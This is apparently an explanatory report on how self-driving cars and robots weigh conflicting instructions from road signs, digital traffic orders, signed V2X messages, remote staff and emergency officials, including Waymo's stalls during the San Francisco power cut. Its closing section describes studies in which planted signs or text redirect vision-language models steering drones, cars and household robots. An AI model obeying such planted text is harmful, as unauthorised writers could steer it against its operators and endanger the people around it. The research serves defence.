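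Even an accurate record may not state the speed limit as a number. For some roads the entry is "nationalSpeedLimit", and the car must work out the limit from the class of road. For a passenger car, the limit is generally 60 mph on a single carriageway and 70 on a dual carriageway, so a car that confuses the two will get the limit wrong. The model also has free-text descriptions and an extension for unusual rules that don't fit the standard list, which people can read but a car may not be able to act on.

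Authorities and their software suppliers must register before they publish, and each record comes with information identifying the publisher and the time of publication, which helps show where the record came from. But a supplier can publish on a council's behalf, so the publisher isn't always the issuer. Neither a valid signature nor a correct code for the council shows that the council had power over the road or that the record matches the sealed order.

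### One temporary order

Temporary orders best show how the signs on a street can come to differ from the record. Suppose a water company plans to replace a pipe between 2 and 20 March on a country road with a 60 mph limit and no street lighting. The council makes an order for a 30 mph limit and sends the planned dates to the database.

Councils commonly write an order for roadworks to last up to 18 months, in case the work overruns, but to apply only while signs are on display. That way they don't need a new order for every delay. As a result, the order, the planned works and the actual restriction can all end on different days.

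| Date | On the road | In the record | Limit in law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | No signs, as the crew is two days late | 30 | 60 |
| 4 March | 30 mph signs at both ends | 30 | 30 |
| 11 March | A lorry has flattened the signs at one end | 30 | Doubtful for drivers from that end |
| 18 March | The crew has finished early and taken the signs away | 30 | 60 |
| 23 March, if the crew forgot a sign | One 30 mph sign | No current limit | Arguably 30 |

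On 2 and 18 March, the record is out of date and a camera is the better source. The council could correct the record by updating the planned dates, if someone tells it in time. The information is often already in Street Manager, a separate public database. The Department for Transport's *Street works* explains that those who dig up roads must send a notice within two hours of starting or stopping work, and these notices appear in Street Manager. But a notice that work has stopped doesn't show that the crew has removed the signs. Some utility companies suggested in 2022 that the Department connect the two databases, which would at least prompt councils to check.

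On 11 March, the record is more useful than the camera. Workers are still in the trench, but the camera on a car arriving from the damaged end shows what looks like an ordinary 60 mph road. A court probably couldn't convict the driver of speeding, though passing the workers at 60 mph would still be dangerous.

The forgotten sign may be all that keeps the limit in force, because the order has more than a year left to run and applies while signs are on display. The sign looks like a leftover, and the record would seem to confirm this because the planned dates have passed. If the council then revokes the order, the sign loses its authority, but a camera would detect no change in it.

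A mistake in the original order is worse than any of these. If the council names the wrong road, its crew may put the signs on that road and its staff may enter it in the database. The signs and the record will then agree, but the workers in the trench will have no protection.

### When the record and the street disagree

Neither section 93 nor the Department's public page for the database contains a rule for which source a vehicle should follow when its camera and D-TRO data conflict. Such a rule could go in the Statement of Safety Principles, which must set out how safely self-driving vehicles should drive. The government can't authorise any vehicle as self-driving until the statement takes effect. A consultation on the draft closed on 9 September 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport and Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles closes consultation*.

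The Act does include a general test of whether a vehicle drives legally. According to the explanatory notes, *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2024), the risk that the vehicle commits a traffic infraction must be acceptably low. The vehicle commits an infraction if it does anything that would be an offence, or lead to a penalty charge, if a person did it. That depends on the law of orders and signs rather than the database, so driving at 60 isn't legal merely because the database gave 60 as the limit.

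The test is awkward to apply when the sign is missing, because Section 85 prevents a conviction without cancelling the limit. One could argue that a self-driving car exceeding an unsigned 30 mph limit commits no infraction, because no court could convict a human driver who did the same. One could also argue that the offence exists and Section 85 only bars the conviction. The second reading would make the database much more important, because cars would have to obey limits that human drivers can't see. But the Act also requires vehicles to drive safely, so a car with data on the roadworks would have good reason to slow down on either reading.

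EU rules on traffic data don't decide between the sign and the order either. Delegated Regulation 2022/670 makes official speed limit data available through national access points. It covers road data in general, whoever holds it, whereas section 93 deals with the body that has the power to make the rule. The British design has the advantage of tying the data more closely to the issuer. The ISO 24315 standards, on the management of electronic traffic regulations, are meant to provide a common way to deliver trustworthy, machine-readable rules to vehicles. If they succeed, a car could use the same software in several countries, but the software would still have to account for the legal weight each country gives to the data.

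Until there is a rule, a D-TRO is probably best used to alert a car to a possible restriction ahead. If the record shows a temporary 30 mph limit, the car can slow down and look for signs and workers. If it finds neither, it can treat the record as probably out of date and report the mismatch to the council. This approach does little harm when the record is wrong, and it protects the workers when the signs are down.

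In the reverse case, where a sign has no record, how much doubt that should raise depends heavily on how complete the database is. Take the earlier example of 1,000 signs, 980 valid and 20 bad, and suppose none of the 20 has a record. If the database covers only a fifth of the valid signs, 784 valid ones have no record, so 98% of the signs without records are valid and a missing record is hardly a reason for doubt. If it covers 95% of the valid signs, only 49 of them lack a record, and 29% of the signs without records are bad. That justifies a closer look, but a car that ignored every sign without a record would still be wrong about 71% of the time.

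## Signed messages between vehicles and the road

A car that uses Britain's digital traffic orders has to download them, and its copy may be days old by the time the car reaches the roadworks. A roadside transmitter could send the same restriction straight to passing cars. Vehicle-to-everything (V2X) messages are short, digitally signed radio messages between vehicles and roadside equipment. In the United States, the signature and certificate formats come from the IEEE 1609.2 standard, and the European and Chinese formats are based on it.

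A signature gives a car better evidence of who issued an instruction than any road sign can, but it doesn't show that the message is correct, for example that a traffic light is red.

### One car's messages in the American system

A connected car approaching a junction with traffic lights broadcasts its position, speed and recent path in a basic safety message up to ten times a second. *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault and colleagues, 2018) describes the American system of certificates that lets the junction and other vehicles check where such a message came from. The system was designed for 300 million vehicles and about 300 billion certificates a year.

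After a separate service confirms that the car's radio is eligible, the car gets an enrolment certificate. It uses this certificate only to request the short-lived certificates that it sends with its broadcasts.

Short-lived certificates protect the driver's privacy. They contain no name or number plate, but anyone with a few receivers could still follow a car that used the same certificate every day. The car therefore gets at least 20 certificates for each week and switches between them, perhaps every five minutes. That makes 1,040 a year per car, which accounts for the 300 billion. An earlier trial used a separate certificate for every five minutes of the year, or 105,120, and most of them expired while the car was parked. Storing three years' supply in every car would have cost too much. But because the cheaper design makes 20 certificates valid at once, someone who takes over one car's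 radio can pose as 20 cars.

The system must also stop its own staff from tracking drivers, so it divides the work between organisations. A registration authority deals with the car, and a different authority issues the certificates. The keys are built so that neither can follow the car alone. Let *G* be a fixed point on an elliptic curve, chosen so that multiplying *G* by a secret number is easy but working back to the number is infeasible. The car picks a secret number *a* and sends the registration authority *A* = *aG*, along with a function *f* that generates further numbers. For certificate number *i*:

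1. The registration authority computes *A* + *f*(*i*)*G* and passes it on without identifying the car.
2. The issuing authority picks a random number *c*, adds *cG*, and certifies the result as a public key.
3. The issuing authority encrypts *c* and the certificate so that only the car can read them. The car then computes its private key, *a* + *f*(*i*) + *c*.

If *a* is 5, *f*(1) is 3 and *c* is 4, the private key is their sum, 12, and the public key is 12*G*. The registration authority knows which car made the request but not the value of *c*, so it can't recognise the finished key on the road. The issuing authority knows the finished key but not which car it belongs to. The method also lets a car get years of certificates from a single request.

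When the junction receives the car's message, it checks that the certificate leads back to a root authority it already trusts, is in date and isn't on a revocation list. It then checks the signature and the time of the message. It must also check what the certificate permits. Under IEEE 1609.2, a certificate lists the kinds of message its holder may sign and can restrict them to a region. A car's certificate allows it to report its own position but not the state of a traffic light. If the car broadcast a false red light under its certificate, the signature would be valid, but a receiver that checked the permissions would reject the message.

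If a car sends false information, other vehicles can report it to a misbehaviour authority, which can revoke its certificates. A car with three years' supply may hold 3,120 certificates, too many to list individually. Each certificate therefore contains a value that lets a single entry on the revocation list identify all the car's remaining certificates, without exposing those it used before it began to misbehave. The registration authority also refuses to supply the car with new certificates. Devices with little memory may store only the most important entries on the list, but they must store at least 10,000. With 300 million vehicles, 10,000 entries are enough to list one vehicle in 30,000.

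### The European and Chinese versions

A European car also enrols first and then requests short-lived certificates, called authorisation tickets. *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022) treats these as equivalent to pseudonyms. The main difference is who checks the enrolment. *Comparison of Credential Management Systems* (Chen, 2026) explains that there is no registration authority. The authority that issues tickets forwards part of the request to the enrolment authority, which confirms that the car is properly enrolled. The enrolment authority can stop a misbehaving car from getting new tickets by withholding that confirmation, but this alone doesn't cancel the tickets the car already holds.

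China's system follows the American steps more closely, though a car can use the mobile phone network to set up the secure connection it needs for enrolment. Chen found that the three certificate formats are now fully compatible and that the message formats can be aligned. But each system uses a different signature method by default. Even with compatible formats, a car that crosses from one system to another needs software for the local signature method and a basis for trusting the local root authority.

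### Signal states and in-vehicle signs

A car broadcasts facts about itself, while most instructions go from the road to the car. A connected junction broadcasts a signal phase and timing message (SPaT), which gives the current state of the lights for each movement and, where possible, when it will change. A second message, MAP, describes the lanes, the permitted turns and the speed limit. The American Institute of Transportation Engineers (ITE) requires the two messages to match in its implementation guide for connected junctions. A car that paired the signal data with an outdated lane layout could mistake the turning lane's green arrow for its own signal.

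The guide gives priority to an application that warns drivers who are about to run a red light. Many American lights stay green on the main road until a vehicle arrives on the side road, and the green may then end a tenth of a second later, too soon for a useful warning. The guide's solution is to base the light's timing partly on approaching cars' reports of their own positions. If a car enters a set zone at 12:00:00 and the guaranteed period is 4 seconds, the controller moves the earliest end of the green to 12:00:04.

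In Europe, the in-vehicle information message (IVIM) carries the content of road signs. The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium, a carmakers' group, divides the message into containers for management data, location, sign information and road configuration. An IVIM can give a different speed limit for each lane, which a camera or an ordinary map may not provide.

An IVIM is best understood as advisory. ISO (2016) requires in-vehicle signs to be consistent with what a road sign or electronic sign would show, so the message is a copy of the sign. The EU has general legislation on intelligent transport systems, but CEDR, the association of European road directors, found only a draft of the detailed act for cooperative systems such as V2X. A driver who exceeds the limit therefore breaks the law whether or not the car received a message about it. The limit itself depends on national law. In Germany,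 where the sign itself creates the rule, an IVIM without a corresponding sign would presumably impose no limit. In Sweden, an IVIM could correctly announce a published limit even if the sign for it had fallen down.

### When the message and the lamp disagree

ITE requires road operators to keep the signal data matched to the lamps within a defined tolerance, but this requirement doesn't specify which of the two a car should follow when an operator fails to do so. In the red-light application, the driver looks at the lamp and obeys it, as traffic law requires, so a false message causes a needless or missing warning. A self-driving car has no default choice between the lamp and the message unless its designers supply one.

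The broadcast and the lights can disagree because the controller, the computer that runs the lights, doesn't always control them. If a safety device in the roadside cabinet detects a dangerous fault, such as green lights for conflicting movements, it can override the controller and set the lamps flashing. ITE acknowledges that the controller may not detect this, depending on how the cabinet is wired. The junction could then keep broadcasting a green that no lamp shows. A police officer using the push-buttons in the cabinet can also end a phase earlier than the controller predicted. Where an outside system decides the timing, ITE makes that system responsible for the signal data, since only it can predict the next change.

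The guide's main remedy is to let a junction mark fields as unavailable when it can't determine their values, although the message must always include a valid identifier, time and status. For example, if the predicted time of the next change is unreliable, the junction can broadcast its status and omit that prediction. The status field can also report manual control or a failure. These measures are sensible, but they work only if the equipment has detected the problem.

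Road agencies can look for undetected errors by comparing the message with the lamp. The *Connected Intersection Guidance Document* (2022) describes a test in which a high-resolution camera films the signal head beside a screen displaying the received data, to measure the delay between the two. Utah's transport department (Utah DOT) has developed tools and procedures for such checks and recommends them to other road operators in *Enabling Trust and Deployment Through Verified CIs* (2026). The results matter to carmakers because, according to Utah DOT, the safety applications in production vehicles can't operate without validated broadcasts. The final draft of a new edition of the national guide, which ITE (2026) made available for review from 31 May to 30 June, comes with a separate guide to testing and validation.

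Until such errors are fixed, a car should generally prepare to stop if either the lamp or the message shows red, because running a red light is usually worse than stopping at a green one. It should slow gradually where it can, since the driver behind sees only the lamp.

### Valid signatures on false messages

*Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Misbehaviour Reporting service; Release 2* (2026), from the European standards body ETSI, defines a misbehaving entity as one that sends "false or misleading messages using valid certificates". The definition covers faulty equipment as well as deliberate deception, because the recipient usually can't tell them apart. For example, a car with poor satellite reception may send a correctly signed message that places it in the wrong lane, and a roadside unit may keep broadcasting a correctly signed speed limit for roadworks that have finished.

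In 2018, researchers led from the University of Michigan showed that false data from a single vehicle with valid credentials could cause serious congestion at junctions whose signal control relied on such data. The American credential system hadn't been designed for signal control. Brecht and colleagues describe a risk assessment that covered only warnings to drivers. It found that an attack on the credential system posed no direct danger to life, and that the main risk was drivers switching the radio off after too many false alarms. That conclusion no longer holds once a traffic light or a car acts on the messages without a driver judging them first.

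Brecht and colleagues left the methods for detecting false messages to later work. ETSI now sorts them into five classes:

| What the receiver compares | Example of a suspicious message |
|---|---|
| Values within one message | A car travelling at 900 km/h |
| Earlier messages from the same sender | A car that jumps 2 km in a second |
| Local knowledge, such as a map | A car driving across a lake |
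| The receiver's own sensors | A lorry where the radar finds empty road |
| Other senders, or other types of message | Two cars in exactly the same place |

A report to the misbehaviour authority must include the suspicious message and be signed by the reporting vehicle, so the authority can examine the evidence independently. Encryption and short-lived certificates protect the privacy of both the reporting and the reported vehicle. Reporting doesn't happen in real time, so it mostly protects vehicles that come later. The reporting vehicle must decide what to do about the message without waiting for the authority, and the standard leaves how it does so to the designer.

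The system for reporting misbehaviour is also least developed for instructions. ETSI provides specific report formats for vehicles' position messages and for hazard warnings, but not for the IVIM. Europe's certificate policy for these systems defers its misbehaviour reporting requirements to a future release.

Software that detects malicious V2X data has at least moved beyond simulation. IRT SystemX's *Demonstrate the resilience of mobility services on a real vehicle* (2025) reports what the French research institute calls the first demonstration of such software on a real vehicle. In the same year, 5GAA (2025), an association of carmakers and telecoms companies, still called assessing trust in outside data a "largely unsolved problem". It proposes comparing the trust the evidence supports with the trust the situation requires. As with the earlier threshold for obeying an instruction, emergency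 braking should require stronger evidence than a warning sound.

### Camera, map and message at TNO

TNO, the Dutch applied research organisation, has built a version of intelligent speed assistance that adds the IVIM to the usual camera and map. In 2025, van de Sluis, Altgassen and Schackmann, in *Quality and Trust Indicators of Digital Road Infrastructure Data*, described how it chooses between three speed limits that may conflict:

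1. The radio unit checks each message's signature, format and timing, and discards messages that fail.
2. Separate detectors examine the message, the camera reading and the map data. They check, for example, whether a limit is within the expected range and consistent over time.
3. Each source gets a trust score based on its behaviour over a period. A source has to perform correctly for some time before the system treats it as trustworthy.
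4. Each current limit gets a quality score, which doesn't depend on the source's history. The system recalculates it whenever a source supplies a new value.
5. A two-out-of-three comparison, adjusted for confidence and context, picks the most likely limit. A reading of 30 km/h on a motorway, for instance, counts as implausible.

The system can temporarily exclude a source that misbehaves and report the error to whoever supplied the data.

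Using two scores makes sense because a source's past accuracy can be a poor guide to whether it is right now. A map that has been right all year still has a high trust score on the morning roadworks begin, even though its speed limit is now wrong. A camera that misread a sign the day before may be the only source with the correct limit.

When the paper appeared, the researchers were still planning road tests on the motorways around Eindhoven, using messages that matched the local limits and others with deliberate errors. The car would show the driver the chosen limit but wouldn't control its own speed. TNO's *Automated driving* (2026) confirms that tests on public roads have since taken place, and describes an April 2025 demonstration in which a Renault Scénic determined the limit for its own lane. The car found its lane partly by comparing lampposts and other fixed objects with a detailed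 map. TNO gives no accuracy figures, so it is unclear how much the third source improved the result.

Suppose each of three sources is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent. All three are right 72.9% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), and exactly two are right 24.3% of the time (3 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1). At least two are therefore right 97.2% of the time, so accepting the answer that at least two sources agree on would reduce the share of wrong or undecided results from 10% with a single source to 2.8%.

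Now suppose the map and the message both copy the same official record, which is wrong 10% of the time. They always agree, even when the record is wrong, so the camera can't change the result. The system is therefore right 90% of the time, no better than a single source. In 9% of cases, the camera reads the right limit and the system rejects it.

The car would do better to treat the map and the message as one record and compare it with the camera. The camera and the record are both right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time. When they agree, the limit they give is right in at least 81 cases out of 82, or nearly 99%. They disagree in the other 18%, and the car can tell that it needs more evidence. The car has no more information than before, but it now treats as uncertain most of the cases where it would have missed an error.

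To do this, the car has to know where each limit came from. A signature on the IVIM identifies its sender, which may not be where the data originated. EU efforts to get official speed limits into commercial maps could make the problem worse, because better maps will more often repeat the same record as the message. CCAM, the European partnership for connected and automated driving, reports that a project on detecting slow traffic similarly had to avoid counting the same evidence twice.

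Even independent sources can be out of date at the same time. If a crew puts up a 50 sign while the map and the IVIM still list 80, a simple majority vote picks 80. A car that did this would fail the EU approval test with unlisted signs. TNO's weighting could in principle favour the camera in such a case, and its unpublished results would be most useful here.

### Where V2X is in use in 2026

Most roads still have no V2X equipment, so this third source is unavailable there. The United States has had radio spectrum for V2X since 1999, but the regulator gave part of the band to Wi-Fi and similar uses in 2020, according to GAO (2022), the audit office of Congress. A 2017 proposal to require V2X radios in new cars never became law. ITS International reported that the regulator has since allowed C-V2X, V2X radio based on mobile phone technology, to operate in the remaining band without temporary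 waivers.

USDOT's *Saving Lives with Connectivity* sets federal goals for 2028 of having V2X on 20% of the National Highway System and at 25% of the signalled junctions in the 75 largest metropolitan areas. Current work is smaller in scale, with a $60 million federal programme supporting sites in Arizona, Texas and Utah. Each site must demonstrate that its systems are ready before it receives the next round of funding. Texas and Utah held their demonstrations in July and August 2026, according to USDOT's *V2X Accelerator Reaches Critical Milestone*, and Arizona's was due later in the year. Both demonstrations used carmakers' own vehicles as well as add-on radios. During heavy rain at the Texas site, cars still received the registered instruction, the signal state, when drivers could barely see the traffic lights. USDOT's account gives no error rates.

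China has its own certificate standard and credential system, and in 2024 the government named 20 cities and groups of cities for pilot projects that connect vehicles with roadside equipment.

In Europe, the most widely used short-range radio has been ITS-G5, a relative of Wi-Fi that Volkswagen began fitting to the Golf in 2019. The Finnish transport agency Traficom (2024) tested an alternative, C-V2X, at a junction with traffic lights under the EU credential system. The two kinds of radio can't receive each other's signals directly, so a car with only one can miss a valid instruction sent over the other, even if the certificates are in order.

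## Driverless taxis: dark signals, police officers and emergency zones

A power cut can turn off both the traffic lights at a junction and the roadside transmitter. A car then gets no instruction from either and has to follow a general rule instead. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation put hundreds of driverless taxis in San Francisco in this position at once.

### The San Francisco power cut

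The fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city, according to Fortune (2025). Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs the taxis, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where each vehicle stops and then takes its turn. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car could also request confirmation from remote staff before crossing. So many cars did this at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

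*Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes a passenger whose car kept moving through quieter streets, even with people crossing in front of it, then stopped without explanation at a crowded junction a minute from his destination. He spent about three minutes trying to reach customer support before he got out and walked.

The California State Assembly's hearing paper *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in Waymo's data. This figure counts stops, although the county transportation authority, SFCTA, describes it as more than 1,500 stalled taxis. A Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 of its cars entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., so there were about two long stops per car. There was roughly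 one long stop for every four or five dark signals crossed, although some stops may have had causes other than dark signals, such as ordinary gridlock.

SFCTA reports that stopped Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve a car by hand. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call spent 53 minutes on hold. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and explained that the surge in requests from cars, which had kept them stuck, had also slowed its answers to the emergency line. Waymo eventually suspended the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

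Waymo blames the citywide gridlock mainly on the size of the outage and the number of dark signals. It introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and says they had worked in smaller outages. Critics replied that the company should have expected a large outage. The head of George Mason University's autonomy and robotics centre said in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) that "this is not an edge case", because California often loses power. At the March hearing, Waymo declined to give its ratio of remote staff to cars, the figure outsiders would most need to judge its explanation.

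### When every car asks at once

Asking a trusted person works well when doubts are rare and unrelated to one another. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a fleet's cars reach dark signals 400 times a minute and each check takes a member of staff one minute. If the cars ask for a check in 5% of these encounters, the company needs 20 staff to handle the requests. If they ask in 25%, it needs 100.

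With only 20 staff, the queue grows by 80 cars a minute. After five minutes, 400 cars are waiting, and the next car to join will wait 20 minutes for a one-minute answer. The queue would eventually stop growing, because a waiting car can't reach another junction, but by then hundreds of taxis would be standing in the road.

The number of staff needed is the number of encounters per minute, multiplied by the share in which cars request a check and by the length of each check in minutes. A power cut can increase all three. More signals go dark, crowds at junctions lead more cars to request checks, and each check probably takes longer when the junction is crowded. A company that sets its staffing by ordinary days will therefore have too few staff during such a power cut.

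Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, suspects that the way companies manage the queue can make matters worse. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he notes that some taxis were blocking others, so staff may have needed to free particular cars first. He adds that extra staff wouldn't help if the mobile network failed along with the power, or if a car rejected everything the remote staff suggested. A car can reject suggestions because remote assistants don't drive it. *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, from the California Department of Motor Vehicles, distinguishes a remote assistant, who gives a car information, advice or new goals, from a remote driver, who steers and brakes.

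A remote assistant may also have little evidence that the car lacks, since much of what the assistant sees can come from the car's own cameras. Knowing that the power was out across that part of the city would have settled a large share of the doubts on 20 December. Waymo's software update gives every car information about regional outages, so that cars can treat dark signals as four-way stops "more decisively" and presumably request help less often.

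This is a better remedy than hiring enough staff for the worst day of the year, but a wrong outage report could lead every car in the area to make the same mistake, whereas two remote assistants will sometimes make different ones. An outage report also doesn't show whether someone is directing traffic at the junction ahead. Police officers did so at some junctions that day, and their signals take precedence over the rules for an unlit junction. The more decisively a car crosses, the better it needs to be at detecting an officer.

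California's new reporting rules may miss this kind of failure. Companies must now report an "immobilization", which the Assembly's paper describes as a stop in an active lane after which someone has to retrieve or drive the car. San Francisco's transport agency warned that companies could leave out cars that are waiting for remote help. On that reading, Waymo might have had to report only the 63 or so retrievals, about 4% of the long stops.

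### Officers' signals and emergency scenes

In California, a company that wants to deploy driverless cars must certify that it designed them to comply with the state's Vehicle Code and local ordinances, except when safety requires otherwise. It must also describe to the Department how its cars interact safely with first responders. The city's transport agency objected to the state relying on descriptions when it could ask for evidence of performance.

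The agency gave its reasons in a letter to the Department two days before the power cut (SFMTA, 2025). It reported that driverless cars frequently pull around motorcycle officers and traffic control officers who are trying to close a lane or a road. The cars presumably detect the officer but treat the motorcycle as an obstacle to pass, and so wrongly ignore an instruction. Escorts for visiting dignitaries are harder still, because officers clear the route quickly with a mixture of shouts, whistles, posture and arm signals. Officers found that they had to park a motorcycle directly in front of each driverless car to keep it out of the motorcade. The agency gives no count of these incidents, which it says are difficult to document, so the letter is evidence of a recurring problem but can't be used to estimate the error rate.

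Driverless cars have also obeyed instructions they should have ignored. In 2023, activists immobilised some by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. A cone is a perceived instruction with a standard form, and that form was enough to stop a car, no matter who had put it there.

At an emergency scene, responders also need to know whether a driverless car has recognized their instructions. SFMTA describes a crash near a freeway on-ramp where firefighters found injured people in an overturned vehicle and as many as five or six driverless cars stopped close by. The firefighters couldn't tell whether those cars would stay still, so they built barriers to protect themselves and their patients. With a human driver, an officer can ask the driver to switch off the engine and watch it happen. An earlier draft of the state's rules would have required an indicator on the outside of the car, including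 a signal that it would remain stopped. The Department dropped this requirement after the industry objected, and the adopted rules require only a light or display in the cabin showing when the car is driving itself.

Since 1 July 2026, responders have also been able to give instructions by speaking to the company's remote staff through a device on the car. They must be able to reach someone within 30 seconds, and the staff must be able to immobilise the car, let the responder move it, or move it as the responder directs. This replaces a gesture that software might misread with a spoken instruction to a person. It suits a single stopped taxi, but an officer clearing a motorcade route doesn't have 30 seconds, and a firefighter facing six taxis may need six conversations.

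### California's geofencing directives

A directive to the whole fleet avoids talking to the cars one at a time. California's legislature created this power in 2024, and the Department adopted the detailed rules on 28 April 2026. The provisions on emergencies took effect on 1 July. Under section 38751 of the Vehicle Code, as published by FindLaw, a directive works as follows:

1. An official notifies the company of a wish to begin issuing directives. The company has 30 business days to provide the information needed to send them.
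2. In an emergency, the official sends the company a message that identifies the area, for example by address, junction or coordinates, and states how long cars must avoid it.
3. Within two minutes of receiving it, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area.
4. The restriction ends at the stated time unless an official extends it.

The same law requires companies to answer calls to a dedicated emergency line within 30 seconds.

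The California DMV's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), describes a stricter rule than the one adopted, requiring cars inside the area to leave and barring others from entering. The adopted text, *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, gives the company two minutes to direct its fleet but sets no separate deadline for the cars to be gone. At 25 mph, a car covers more than 0.8 miles in two minutes, so a taxi could still drive into a small cordon before the company tells it not to.

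The Department also changed how a directive ends. Its earlier draft kept an area closed until the agency that had closed it reopened it. SFMTA objected that this would take up dispatchers' time, and the final version follows the statute, which sets a fixed duration that officials can extend. Like a short-lived certificate, the directive expires without anyone having to remember to withdraw it. But if a fire outlasts the first estimate and nobody extends the directive, taxis may return while the crew is still at work.

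### Who may send a directive, and who checks

The law's definition of an emergency response official "includes, but is not limited to" dispatchers, police and other peace officers, and first responders, including fire and ambulance crews. The section doesn't limit officials to their own city or county, or reserve directives for senior staff. Its wording suggests that any emergency response official may close a street, but a company that knows a sender is a firefighter may still not know whether that firefighter is entitled to close a particular one.

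Neither section 38751 nor the geofencing provisions of the deployment rules set out how the company must verify the sender. The message can be sent by any "commonly available communication methods", and the law doesn't require a digital signature. Companies and agencies can use the set-up period to agree on a verification method, but the rules leave that choice to them. Companies must also certify that their cars meet current industry standards for defending against cyber-attacks and "false vehicle control commands". That duty concerns the vehicles, and a false message to the company's office may not count as a vehicle control command.

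A light check is defensible for an ordinary directive. Obeying a false one mostly loses the company some fares and delays its passengers, while ignoring a genuine one may put a taxi in a fire engine's path. If ignoring a genuine directive does 19 times as much harm as obeying a false one, the earlier formula gives a threshold of 1 in 20 for the chance that the directive is genuine. The company should then act on almost any plausible message and check the sender afterwards. But a directive to avoid half the city for a day could strand many passengers. The company should confirm that kind with the agency through a contact it already has, and two minutes is enough for one phone call if somebody answers.

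### When a directive and an officer disagree

Suppose a dispatcher closes six blocks around a gas leak until 16:00, and a police officer at the edge waves a taxi into the closed area because the diversion is jammed. The company must direct its fleet to avoid the area, but it must also have staff who can move the car as an official directs. The dispatcher and the officer are both emergency response officials, and neither section 38751 nor the geofencing provisions of the deployment rules rank one above the other.

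The rules for heavy driverless lorries come closest to resolving a conflict of authority. When conditions on an approved route require a detour, remote staff must follow directions from first responders and traffic control personnel, even onto roads that the lorry would normally have to avoid. This settles conflicts between an official on the scene and the lorry's route limits, but not conflicts between two officials.

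International rules can't settle it either. The United Nations adopted a global framework for driverless systems in June 2026, but Californian law has to determine which of two Californian officials has final authority.

The officer can see the street and is probably right about the traffic, but may not know about the gas. It would be safer for a car to obey an officer at once when told to stop or leave the area. If the officer directs it further in, remote staff should check with the dispatcher first. When a car has to cross the cordon to leave as the directive requires, a firefighter standing over a hose may need it to stay where it is, and the car should obey the firefighter.

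### Since July 2026

There appears to be no public report since July of an official using a directive or of a company failing to follow one. But complaints about blocked responders and attempts to regulate have continued. In July, the federal road safety regulator told robotaxi companies to make changes by the end of the month, according to KFBK News Radio's *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies* (2026). *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that a Bay Area congressman introduced a bill the same month to standardise how driverless cars behave around emergency crews.

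California has since passed a law that allows local fines of up to $10,000 when a driverless car obstructs responders for more than 30 minutes, and requires companies to provide stronger operator support from 2028 (IBTimes UK, *California Robotaxi Law 2028*, 2026). The fines could apply in a case like that of the ambulance that waited 40 minutes, but not when a car blocks a fire engine for ten minutes, which can also be fatal.

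In November 2026, the state ordered Waymo off California's freeways because of an "imminent hazard". The company linked the order to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Geofencing directives would rarely help in construction zones, because the law defines an emergency as a sudden, unexpected occurrence and most roadworks are planned. For planned work, a company needs advance notice of each closure, such as Britain's digital traffic orders could provide, and cars that can recognise the cones and signs at the site.

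## Robots and vehicles that obey printed text

Some signs at a roadworks site show a number in a red ring, which a camera system can match against a catalogue of official signs. Others carry a sentence that appears in no catalogue, perhaps written by hand. To handle these, engineers have begun to give robots and vehicles vision-language models, which process images and text together and can read writing in a picture. A robot with such a model can heed a note that the paint on a shelf is still wet, but it can also obey a note from someone who has no right to give it orders.

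### How writing in view becomes an instruction

Suppose an operator types a command for a warehouse robot to take a box to bay 4, and the robot's camera supplies a picture of the corridor. The software converts the command and the picture into numbers in compatible formats, and a language model generates a plan from both. The model can read a notice on the corridor wall much as it reads the command, but nothing in the picture reliably identifies who wrote the notice, whether it is a safety warning, an advertisement or a planted instruction. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) call the result "trust boundary confusion".

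Some robots turn the scene into text before a model plans their actions. *When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) simulated a household team of such robots using one small model, GPT-4o-mini. Text from a printed notice would enter as an observation, but the model receives observations and the task together. The model also planned for the whole team in a single request, so false text in one robot's observations could affect what the others did. Making a separate request for each robot reduced this problem but did not eliminate it.

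A better camera wouldn't help here, because the camera and the reading software may both work perfectly. By contrast, a European car that shows 80 beside a sign marked 50 has misread the sign. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) call the missing element "semantic authority" in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, a survey of attacks and defences. A robot needs to determine what a piece of writing is allowed to change, as well as what it means. Software agents have the same difficulty with instructions hidden in web pages and files.

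### False signs for drones and cars

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, measured how often a false sign could change a model's decision. They used GPT-4o and InternVL2.5, a smaller model that anyone can download, in four settings:

- A drone had to choose the safer of two roofs for an emergency landing.
- A driving program had to choose an action, such as braking, from the pictures taken by a car's six cameras.
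- A search drone had to pick out a particular police car from the air.
- A small robotic vehicle had to stop for an obstacle in a real building.

An attack succeeded if the model gave the answer the attacker wanted. The models sometimes gave that answer with no sign present, so the researchers also measured how often this happened. The figures below come from images the researchers had not used to design the signs.

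| Setting | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, false sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, false sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
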